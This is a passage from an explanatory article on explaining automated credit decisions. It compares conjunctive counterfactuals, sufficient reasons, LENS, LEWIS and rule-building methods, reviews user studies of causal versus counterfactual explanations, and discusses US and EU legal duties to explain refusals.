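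We could instead give a set the value 1 if changing its features can reverse the decision. For every model and every person, the scores would be the same as those based on sufficiency, provided the program has complete information about both the reasons and the changes. Shapley's formula averages over all the orders in which features can be added to a set one at a time, and a feature that makes the set sufficient in one order makes the set able to reverse the decision in the opposite order.

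These scores still can't replace a counterfactual. A score of zero for the job, like SHAP's small score, doesn't mean that she can safely give it up.

SHAP's highest-ranked pixels partly overlap with those in minimal change sets. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a model to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones and, for each of 100 images, collected the pixels in the 100 smallest change sets. About 60 of the 784 pixels appeared in these sets, and 40% of those were also among SHAP's roughly 60 highest-ranked pixels, compared with about 8% expected by chance. Many of the change sets were single pixels near the edge, where the generated digits sometimes had stray grey dots, and the researchers concluded that the model was using these dots to spot the fakes.

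### What must stay the same

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, add what both lists leave out. Their "conjunctive counterfactual" has three parts: the features to change, their new values, and the features that must keep their present values. Every input that meets these conditions receives a different decision, whatever its other features are. Their worked example happens to use the same formula as our lender and the same applicant:

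| Change | Must stay the same | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| add collateral | steady job | guarantor |
| add a guarantor | nothing | job, collateral |

This is the advice that a plain list of changes couldn't give her.

The features to change form a minimal change set. To find the features that must stay fixed, the program computes a sufficient reason for the decision at the counterfactual point. The approved applicant with a job and collateral has the sufficient reason {job, collateral}. Collateral is the feature that changed, so the job must stay fixed.

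This works only if the sufficient reason contains all the recommended changes, and it always does. Suppose that fixing the features in a set A at their counterfactual values guarantees the new decision. If the applicant takes those values on A and keeps the rest of her record as it was, she gets the new decision. The only features she has changed are those in both A and the minimal change set. No smaller part of a minimal change set can reverse the decision, so A must contain all of it.

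The algorithm makes two passes through the features:

1. Start with every feature free to change.
2. Take each feature in turn and ask a solver whether the decision can still change with that feature back at the applicant's value. If so, fix it there and keep the solver's example as the counterfactual point.
3. The features that are still free form the minimal change set. If wanted, move the counterfactual point further from the decision boundary by adjusting these features.
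4. Now fix every feature at the counterfactual point's values. For each one outside the change set, ask whether the new decision remains guaranteed without it. If so, release it.
5. Return the changes, their new values and the features that are still fixed from step 4.

The order of the features in step 2 determines which counterfactual we get. For our applicant, taking the features in the order job, collateral, guarantor gives "add a guarantor", and the reverse order gives "add collateral, keep your job". Both passes need at most one solver call per feature, but a call can be slow if the model is large.

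### Results on 3,755 predictions

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva trained a boosted tree ensemble and a small neural network on each of 21 public datasets, and explained the same 3,755 predictions for each kind of model. An explanation took 2.1 seconds on average for the tree ensembles (median 0.5) and 0.3 seconds for the networks. The median number of features to change was one for both kinds of model. No run reached the five-minute limit.

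The conjunctive method was compared with a more literal version of Lewis's theory, the closest-world counterfactual, which uses "or" to join all the inputs that reverse the decision with the fewest changed features. For our applicant, that is "collateral or a guarantor". The program has to find all of these inputs before it can stop, and on the tree ensembles it ran out of time for 428 of the 3,755 predictions. Where it finished, there were typically 19 closest inputs, but in one case 17,697. The comparison favours the conjunctive method because that method has to find only one counterfactual. But the closest-world version leaves out any route that takes more changes. For the model in the last row of the first table, it would keep the removal of x₁ and drop the other two routes.

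A guarantee usually didn't require extra changes. The conjunctive counterfactuals changed no more features than DiCE's in 87% of cases on the tree ensembles and 80% on the networks. They aren't always the shortest, though, because a minimal change set contains nothing unnecessary, but a different set may be smaller. On a DNA dataset called promoters, the networks' conjunctive counterfactuals changed 6.1 features on average, compared with 4.2 for DiCE's.

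One could also add the guarantee afterwards, by taking a counterfactual point from another method and computing a sufficient reason for it. The researchers tried this with DiCE, with Wachter's method, and with Growing Spheres, which searches in widening shells around the person:

| | Features free to vary | Guarantee covers only one point | Guarantee omits a recommended change |
|---|---|---|---|
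| **Tree ensembles** | | | |
| Conjunctive counterfactuals | 58.3% | 0.2% | never |
| DiCE | 57.3% | 0.1% | 22.6% |
| Growing Spheres | 51.7% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Wachter | 56.4% | 0.2% | 99.2% |
| **Neural networks** | | | |
| Conjunctive counterfactuals | 22.2% | 11.8% | never |
| DiCE | 22.1% | 11.8% | 9.2% |
| Growing Spheres | 8.6% | 37.8% | 6.1% |
| Wachter | 19.7% | 7.5% | 82.6% |

DiCE with a guarantee added is nearly as good. It leaves as many features free and takes about as long (1.8 seconds against 2.1 on the tree ensembles). The main difference, shown in the last column, is that for 22.6% of DiCE's points on the tree ensembles, the guarantee held without some of the changes DiCE recommended. In those cases, the guarantee omitted an average of 43% of the recommended changes.

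Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva see this as a weakness of adding the guarantee afterwards, but it could equally be used to improve DiCE's advice. If a sufficient reason for the new decision omits a recommended change, the person doesn't need to make that change, so a lender could delete it from the letter.

The share of free features is also inflated because it includes features that the model never uses. Among the features that the tree ensembles did use, 48.9% were free. On the promoters dataset, the tree ensemble used only one of the 58 features, so the 98.3% that were free were all features it never used.

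### Small networks and long lists

The networks in these tests had at most 60 inputs and 1,121 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Marques-Silva sees no improvement since 2019 in computing sufficient reasons for neural networks. Researchers have turned to weaker guarantees that hold only within some distance of the input.

Even for these small networks, an average of 20.6 features had to stay the same, compared with 8.2 for the tree ensembles. In 21.8% of the network cases, every unchanged feature had to keep its exact value, so the guarantee covered only the counterfactual point. Moving the point away from the decision boundary reduced this share to the 11.8% in the table. An applicant who learns that she must raise her income and keep twenty other features the same probably can't use that explanation, even though it is correct.

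The method's lack of a plausibility constraint may partly explain the length. The guarantee has to hold for every combination of values, including a 22-year-old with thirty years of employment, so a feature may have to stay fixed only to rule out people who don't exist. Without a plausibility constraint, the recommended change may also be unrealistic. Other researchers have added background knowledge to sufficient reasons, and one could do the same here.

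The solver also needs the model, translated into logic or equations. The lender has the model, but an applicant or outside auditor may only be able to submit records and see the decisions.

### Estimating sufficiency with queries

Without access to the model's internals, a program can estimate how nearly sufficient a condition is. Watson and colleagues define the sufficiency of a condition c for an outcome y as

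P(f(z) = y | z satisfies c)

where z comes from a chosen set of comparison cases, the context. They prove that the precision of an anchor is exactly this quantity for the decision the model made. A counterfactual search, in turn, looks for the cheapest condition that is sufficient for the opposite decision. The same program can therefore find both rules and counterfactuals, with only the target outcome changed.

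With all eight possible applicants as the context, "guarantor" has a sufficiency of 1 for approval, "collateral" has 3/4, and "job and collateral" has 1. A search for minimal conditions with a threshold of 1 would return "guarantor" and "job and collateral", which match the two conjunctive counterfactuals. If the context contains only people with a steady job, "collateral" alone has a sufficiency of 1. That condition leaves out the need to keep the job because the context already assumes it, so the lender would have to tell the applicant this separately.

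Watson and colleagues used their method, LENS, to run the fair test of feature rankings that Mothilal and Tan's experiments lacked. The test covered 50 German Credit applicants and 25 emails, and compared SHAP's top features with the best set of the same size that LENS could find. LENS found a more sufficient set at every size from one to nine. It was bound to do well because it chooses sets by the measure used in the test, but the result shows that better sets existed.

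When set to find rules with a precision of at least 0.9, Anchors missed that target on 14 of 100 German Credit records, slightly more than the 10% failure rate its settings allow. LENS met the target on every record. On the Adult data, LENS found counterfactuals that required smaller changes than DiCE's for most of the 50 people tested.

The link between reasons and changes holds in one example, where a model wrongly rated the sentence "read book forget movie" as positive. LENS found that "read", "forget" and "movie" were together sufficient for this rating, and that replacing any one of them with a neutral word reversed it. The theorem predicts this result, since one reason with three parts gives three single changes.

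The second sentence was "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched", which the model rated as negative. LENS listed "choose" alone as sufficient for that rating, but replacing only "even" made the rating positive. By the theorem, that can't happen if "choose" is a sufficient reason. LENS tests sufficiency by putting words into a sentence of placeholders, but it tests changes by taking words out of the full sentence. A program that estimates reasons and counterfactuals separately can therefore produce contradictory results unless it uses the same set of inputs for both.

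LENS examines every subset of features, so it suits only data with a moderate number of features. For the spam experiments, the researchers reduced each email to about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line.

### LEWIS

LEWIS, which Sainyam Galhotra, Romila Pradhan and Babak Salimi presented in 2021, uses causal versions of necessity and sufficiency from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Necessity is the probability that a refused person without collateral would have been approved with it. Sufficiency is the probability that an approved person with collateral would have been refused without it. The method can account for the effect of changing one feature on others. According to Watson and colleagues, it gives upper and lower bounds if the causal relations aren't known well enough for an exact figure.

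Pearl's necessity for the missing collateral is 1/2 if all eight applicants are equally likely and the features don't affect one another. Of the two refused applicants without collateral, only the one with a job would be approved if they had it. The missing collateral scored 1 on Mothilal and Tan's measure and 2/3 on Watson and colleagues', so anyone who reports a necessity score should state which definition it uses.

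Galhotra and colleagues call non-causal uses of necessity and sufficiency "incorrect and misleading". Watson and colleagues find this odd, and their framework allows logical, probabilistic and causal readings. The stricter view seems right for advice about the world, where taking a new job also resets an applicant's length of employment. It seems too strict for questions about the model's formula, because anyone can test the formula by changing one input.

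### Using a counterfactual search to build rules

*Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (Geng, Schleich and Suciu, 2022) applies the theorem's main idea to black-box models. Its rules consist of conditions such as "income at most 500", and a rule is "globally consistent" if every possible input that satisfies it gets the bad outcome.

Checking this directly is far harder than finding a counterfactual. Suppose there are 34 features with N possible values each. Trying every change to ten chosen features takes N¹⁰ queries, but checking a rule that fixes those ten means trying every combination of the other 24, which takes N²⁴. Geng and colleagues instead give the job to an existing counterfactual program:

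1. Start with a candidate rule, say "no guarantor".
2. Ask for a counterfactual that leaves the rule's features alone. The program finds "add collateral", so the rule isn't consistent.
3. Add the changed feature to the rule, which becomes "no guarantor and no collateral".
4. Ask again. The program finds nothing, so accept the rule.

On the Adult data, 97.4% of the rules from MinSetCover, a competing method, were not globally consistent, because it checks only the records in a database. About 87% of Anchors' rules also failed, because Anchors accepts a small share of exceptions by design and a single exception makes a rule inconsistent. Both of the new methods that build rules from counterfactuals always produced globally consistent rules, and the rules from the greedy version had no redundant conditions.

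The check is only as reliable as the counterfactual search. Many programs try just a few values of each feature, so they can miss a counterfactual, and the lender would then accept a rule that has exceptions. When a solver reports "no counterexample", however, it has proved that none exists.

Geng and colleagues want rules because a counterfactual can seem unfair. In their example, an insurer rejects Bob and tells him he would be accepted if he gave up smoking, but his friend Charlie smokes and was accepted. The rule "everyone who smokes and has a blood pressure of at least 140 is refused" explains the difference, though it includes no advice for Bob. With their method, the insurer could give him both the rule and a counterfactual, since the program finds counterfactuals while searching for the rule.

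### What the axioms rule out

Amgoud and Cooper state nine requirements for counterfactual explainers and identify seven combinations that no explainer can meet for every model and every person. Besides the one about new values that guarantee a different decision, three of them limit what a unified explanation can look like:

- An explainer can't always return a non-empty list of values that are both true of the person now and new to her. This is obvious once stated, but it means that one list can't serve as both the reason and the advice.
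- It can't always return present values whose loss would guarantee a different decision no matter what replaced them. For some decisions no such values exist.
- It can't always give everyone with the same decision the same non-empty explanation and cite only facts that are true of each of them. A standard letter to all refused applicants will therefore sometimes be empty or wrong about someone.

None of this rules out an explanation with several parts. Amgoud and Cooper also prove that any list of changes that reverses a person's decision can become a full guarantee if we add some of her present values. For example, "collateral" becomes "collateral and a job", as in the conjunctive counterfactual.

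They criticize minimal change sets that name only features. If a feature has more than two values, like the temperature in the outing example, knowing that some change to it would work is "of no use to a human user", they write, because the set doesn't specify which change. Conjunctive counterfactuals avoid this problem by including the new values.

### What the hardness results rule out

Checking a counterfactual is much easier than checking a guarantee. If the model is a known logical formula, a program can evaluate it once to check that a change reverses one person's decision. Amgoud and Cooper prove that checking whether the new values rule out the old decision for everybody is co-NP-complete, so no efficient method exists for all formulas unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt but nobody has disproved.

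*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects results on how hard explanations are to compute for different models. For a linear classifier, both the closest counterfactual and the smallest sufficient reason are easy to find. For a neural network with ReLU units, finding the closest counterfactual is NP-complete, and finding the smallest sufficient reason belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe is harder.

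They also prove that accepting an approximate answer doesn't help in the worst case. Unless P = NP, no efficient program can guarantee a value of Wachter's objective within any fixed factor of the best possible, or even within a factor that grows exponentially with model size. This holds for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, sums of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, all with yes-or-no inputs. The proofs show that a program with such a guarantee could decide whether any given logical formula has a solution.

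These results describe the worst case. The solver of Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva explained all 3,755 predictions of their tree ensembles, most of them within a second, although the general problem is hard for such models. Its task was easier because it had to find only a minimal change set, not the closest counterfactual. The worst-case results also have limited bearing on continuous features such as income, which researchers have hardly studied in this context.

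Artelt and colleagues suggest that researchers should usually aim for a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of the best one. If an application needs exact explanations, they would limit the choice of model to those that can provide them. A lender could then use a decision tree, for which a program can quickly list every minimal change.

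## Do people and the law need reasons and counterfactuals together?

People often prefer counterfactuals to plain statements of cause, but counterfactuals don't reliably help them understand a system better. Researchers have compared the two in several experiments but seem not to have tested both together against each one alone. US credit law requires reasons but not counterfactuals, while EU law allows either.

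### The smart-home study

In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) showed 17 people six scenes in which an automated home or office did something puzzling. For each scene, they ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation. In one scene, the causal explanation was that a speaker was on because no meeting was going on and the social room wasn't empty. The counterfactual was that the speaker would be off if there were a meeting. The causal explanation is a sufficient reason with two parts, and the counterfactual changes one of them.

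Participants preferred neither kind of explanation overall. They ranked causal explanations first slightly more often than counterfactuals, but also last more often. They favoured causal explanations under time pressure, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation and were able to. On a five-point scale, they rated the language of the causal explanations much higher (4.24 against 2.94) and the content of the counterfactuals slightly higher (3.65 against 3.53).

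The gap in language may be partly due to clumsy templates. One counterfactual was that a door "would be open if it was not before 8:30 a.m.", which is unnatural wording. The findings about context are also fragile, since they come from dividing the answers of 17 personal contacts into small groups. The paper describes the locked door as a scene with an actionable counterfactual and an air-conditioning scene as one without. The printed explanations suggest the reverse, because people can open a window but can't change the time.

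Trapp and colleagues conclude that a system should offer both kinds of explanation and adapt to the situation. They showed participants both kinds, but only asked them to rank one against the other and did not test what they had understood.

### Satisfaction and understanding

*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) measured understanding separately from satisfaction. In the study, 127 people used a simulated app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Participants guessed the app's answer for 40 people and saw the correct answer after each guess, with a counterfactual, a causal explanation or no explanation. They then predicted the app's answers for 40 new people without help.

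| | Counterfactual | Causal | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, both rounds | 64% | 61% | 59% |
| Satisfaction score | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust score | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the group without explanations, but not significantly more accurate than the causal group. Its satisfaction and trust were much higher than the causal group's. Warren and colleagues worry that an explanation people like but learn little from could lead them to trust a system they don't understand.

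The causal explanations were weak examples of a reason, though. "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units" mentions only one of the app's five inputs, so it is far from a sufficient reason. The matching counterfactual, that he would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4, gives a value on each side of the boundary. A rule like those Anchors produces might have done better.

In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) made the content of the explanations more equal by removing the numbers. Participants read either that Zoe was under the limit because she drank few units, or that she would have been over it if she had drunk more. Some participants used a chemical safety app that had the same data under unfamiliar names.

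In the first experiment, 177 people rated 16 explanations and then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases. They found counterfactuals more helpful, but the group that saw counterfactuals predicted only as well as the other group. In the second experiment, 173 people imagined that the new cases were about themselves and decided whether to drive or to handle the chemical. The counterfactual group's decisions matched the app's slightly more often than the other group's did.

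That advantage depended on the case. The counterfactual group did better when driving or handling the chemical was safe, and the causal group did better when it wasn't. Celar and Byrne suggest that explanations have more force when they mention a bad outcome. If so, a rejected applicant might learn more from "we refused you because" than from "we would have approved you if". A simpler possibility is that counterfactuals merely made people readier to go ahead. People would then be right more often in the safe cases and wrong more often in the dangerous ones, without understanding the app any better.

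Two further experiments, with 184 and 186 people, reversed all the app's decisions and explanations. Counterfactuals then had no advantage on any measure. People rated the false explanations as less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, presumably because they already knew something about alcohol. A loan applicant is probably closer to the chemical case, since she has little way to tell that a counterfactual from a surrogate is invalid.

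Other studies also find that people can like an explanation without learning from it. Jasper van der Waa, who worked on local foil trees, later compared rules with examples in a simulated app for people with diabetes. According to Warren and colleagues, the rules helped people identify the decisive feature and made them feel that they understood the app better. Neither rules nor examples helped them predict what the app would do, and people tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. Both kinds of explanation were contrastive, so the study compared formats rather than comparing reasons with counterfactuals.

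Counterfactuals can also improve people's predictions without reliably making them more confident, as they did in an experiment by Wang and Yin described in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025). People's stated preferences are therefore poor evidence of which explanation informs them.

The form of the counterfactual may also matter. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports that counterfactuals giving an interval of values significantly improved people's understanding of a model compared with no explanation. The counterfactual rules of LORE and T-CREx provide something close to such intervals.

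### SHAP, Anchors and DiCE in one experiment

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared four kinds of explanation by asking 288 people, divided into six groups, to accept or reject loan requests. One group had no help, and another saw a model's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its general accuracy. The other four groups saw the same information plus, respectively, SHAP scores, an Anchors rule, three DiCE counterfactuals and three similar past applicants. After eight practice requests, each person decided eight more, three of which the model got wrong.

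Neither SHAP nor DiCE improved decisions significantly by the study's preset standard (p below 0.01), although both came fairly close (p = 0.035 for SHAP and 0.015 for DiCE). Participants found the counterfactuals harder to understand than the SHAP scores. However, ten people in the SHAP group wanted to know where the weights came from, and twelve in the Anchors group said that the rules were hard to understand or lacked reasoning.

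In a later analysis, Cau and Spano separated the model's correct predictions from its mistakes. Counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 when the model was wrong, but the adjustment for cases where it was right is −0.84, which leaves almost no effect. So counterfactuals probably helped people overrule a mistaken model and made little difference otherwise. These results seem to conflict with Cau and Spano's conclusion that counterfactuals led people to rely more on correct predictions. The researchers didn't plan this analysis as a test, so it needs repeating.

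They suggest combining several kinds of explanation so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses, but they didn't try this. Their participants were also in the lender's position and needed to know whether to believe the model, while a rejected applicant needs to know what to do next.

### Planning a second application

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tested explanations on that second problem. Participants acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student's résumé had zero to five stars in four skills, and a logistic regression determined who got in. The counsellors chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable, and each course added one star. They earned a bonus if the new application succeeded, and a larger one if the student could apply sooner.

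The counsellors saw either one counterfactual, a set of improvements that would be enough to change the outcome, or "reason codes", which listed the three most important skills in order. The explanation program had no data on the timetable. The recommended courses took two semesters in half of the conditions and three in the other half, where a different successful plan took only two.

The model's weights, which were 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, show why the second situation is difficult. Suppose a student needs 1.8 more points, and a counterfactual recommends two courses in the first skill and one in the second, which add 2.1. If one of the first skill's courses is in the second semester and the other is in the third, this plan takes three semesters. One course in the first skill and two in the second would add exactly 1.8 and could take only two semesters. A counsellor who knows the skills' order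 of importance might try that, but the counterfactual doesn't show that this option exists.

In the main experiment, reason codes and counterfactuals led to about the same number of successful applications. When the timetable conflicted with the advice, students got in later if their counsellors had counterfactuals rather than reason codes. A second experiment added how much each skill mattered to the reason codes, but this didn't significantly improve the results. In a third, two counterfactuals led to more successful applications than reason codes, but students still got in later when the timetable conflicted with the advice. Participants nevertheless liked reason codes least in all three experiments.

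This is the best evidence that applicants could use both counterfactuals and reasons. A counterfactual gives them a plan that will work, and reasons help them adapt it when it doesn't suit their lives. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) finds a similar pattern in earlier research, where people generally saw counterfactuals as more actionable than feature importance, but badly matched counterfactuals could be worse.

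The task suited reason codes, however, because an extra star always helped. A list of reasons would be a much poorer guide to the credit models Cheon and colleagues studied, where the required change sometimes went in a surprising direction. Upadhyay and colleagues also never gave the counsellors reasons and a single counterfactual together.

### Adding counterfactuals to reasons

Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) came closest to testing a combination in *There Is Not Enough Information*. They told 397 people about applicants whom a company had refused a loan, and gave each of four groups more information than the last. The first group learned only of the refusal. The second also saw the applicant's data, the third saw that plus a ranking of the factors by importance, and the fourth saw all of this plus three counterfactuals, each changing one factor.

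| Most detailed information shown | Felt adequately informed (1 to 5) | Found the system trustworthy (1 to 5) | Wanted more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal | 2.71 | 3.01 | 79% |
| The applicant's data | 2.93 | 3.10 | 46% |
| A ranking of factors | 3.30 | 3.43 | 37% |
| Three counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 | 22% |

Counterfactuals made people feel significantly better informed than the ranking alone did, but didn't significantly increase their trust. Schoeffer and colleagues call their measure of how informed people felt "informational fairness". It covers whether people think the explanation they received was thorough and reasonable, not whether they can use it.

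The reasons in this study were also weak. The ranking described the whole model, so it was the same for every applicant and always began with credit history, even for someone whose credit history was good. Counterfactuals may have added so much because they were the first information about why a particular applicant had failed. They might have added less to a good factual rule.

Nobody in the study saw counterfactuals without the ranking, so the study can't show whether the reasons contributed anything once people had counterfactuals. In *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021) planned to include such a group, but they left it out of the pilot, and the main study didn't have it either. In the pilot, 58 people rated how understandable they found the explanations. The average was 3.17 with the applicant's data, 3.87 with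 the ranking added and 4.12 with counterfactuals as well, but the last increase wasn't significant.

The written answers suggest that people think of reasons first. Participants who knew only that the loan had been refused asked why in 37% of their responses, and asked what the applicant could do about it in 6%. But they were answering a question about what they would need to judge whether the procedure was fair, and the loan was someone else's. A person who still needed the money would probably ask more often what they could do.

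A proper test would give one group no explanation, one a reason, one a counterfactual, and one both. It would measure what people can do afterwards. Our loan applicant, for instance, should be able to say whether collateral would still help if she gave up her job.

### Principal reasons in US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives applicants the right to a statement of specific reasons when a lender turns them down. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to give the principal reasons for the decision. It isn't enough for the lender to say that an applicant didn't reach the qualifying score or meet the lender's internal standards.

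The official commentary on the regulation suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or what would have changed the decision. But the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored, and they must include every factor that was a principal reason.

Some of the methods may not meet this last requirement, because Anchors may return only one of two independent grounds for refusal, and a single counterfactual may leave out the factor that mattered most.

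The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons. It added that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check that the explanations are accurate. In 2023 it warned lenders not to choose the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if that isn't the real reason.

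The duty to give specific reasons comes from the act and the regulation, while circulars only set out a regulator's view. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should confirm the status of any circular before relying on it. The withdrawal didn't change the act or the regulation.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk.

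The Court held that she could require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and she must be able to tell which of her data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

The Court then came close to describing a counterfactual when it said that a national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This strongly supports including counterfactuals, but it doesn't establish that one is always enough, and "how far" suggests more than a single changed record. The right also exists partly so that people can contest decisions. If the company had recorded an unpaid bill by mistake, a counterfactual about income would not help the customer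 discover the error.

Companies can't avoid the duty to explain simply by claiming that the explanation would reveal a trade secret. They have to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in the act's Annex III, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. A person has this right when an organisation bases a decision on such a system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

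The right can apply even if a loan officer made the final decision, as long as that decision was based on the system's output. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR would often apply instead to a fully automated refusal. The article doesn't mention counterfactuals.

Under the act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same definition of high risk, so anyone who wants to rely on it should check the amended text.

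### Which explanation could be enough alone?

The table applies the three duties to each kind of explanation. The US commentary supports using short lists of factors, and the Court of Justice supports showing the effect of different data. The other judgements are inferences from the wording, not rulings.

| | Factual rule alone | List of feature scores alone | Counterfactual alone |
|---|---|---|---|
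| US credit law | Probably, if it includes every principal reason | Yes, if the top factors are specific and accurate; the scores themselves aren't required | Probably not, because it can omit a principal reason |
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet* | Possibly, if it reflects the procedure actually used | Doubtful, because scores don't explain how the data led to the result | Possibly, if it shows the effect of varying the relevant data |
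| AI Act, Article 86 | Only in part; it could give the main elements but not the system's role | Only in part, for the same reason | Doubtful, because the easiest change need not be a main element |

None of the three laws expressly requires both a reason and a counterfactual. A US lender could meet its duty by telling our applicant that she had no collateral and no guarantor, and could also add the counterfactuals if it wished.
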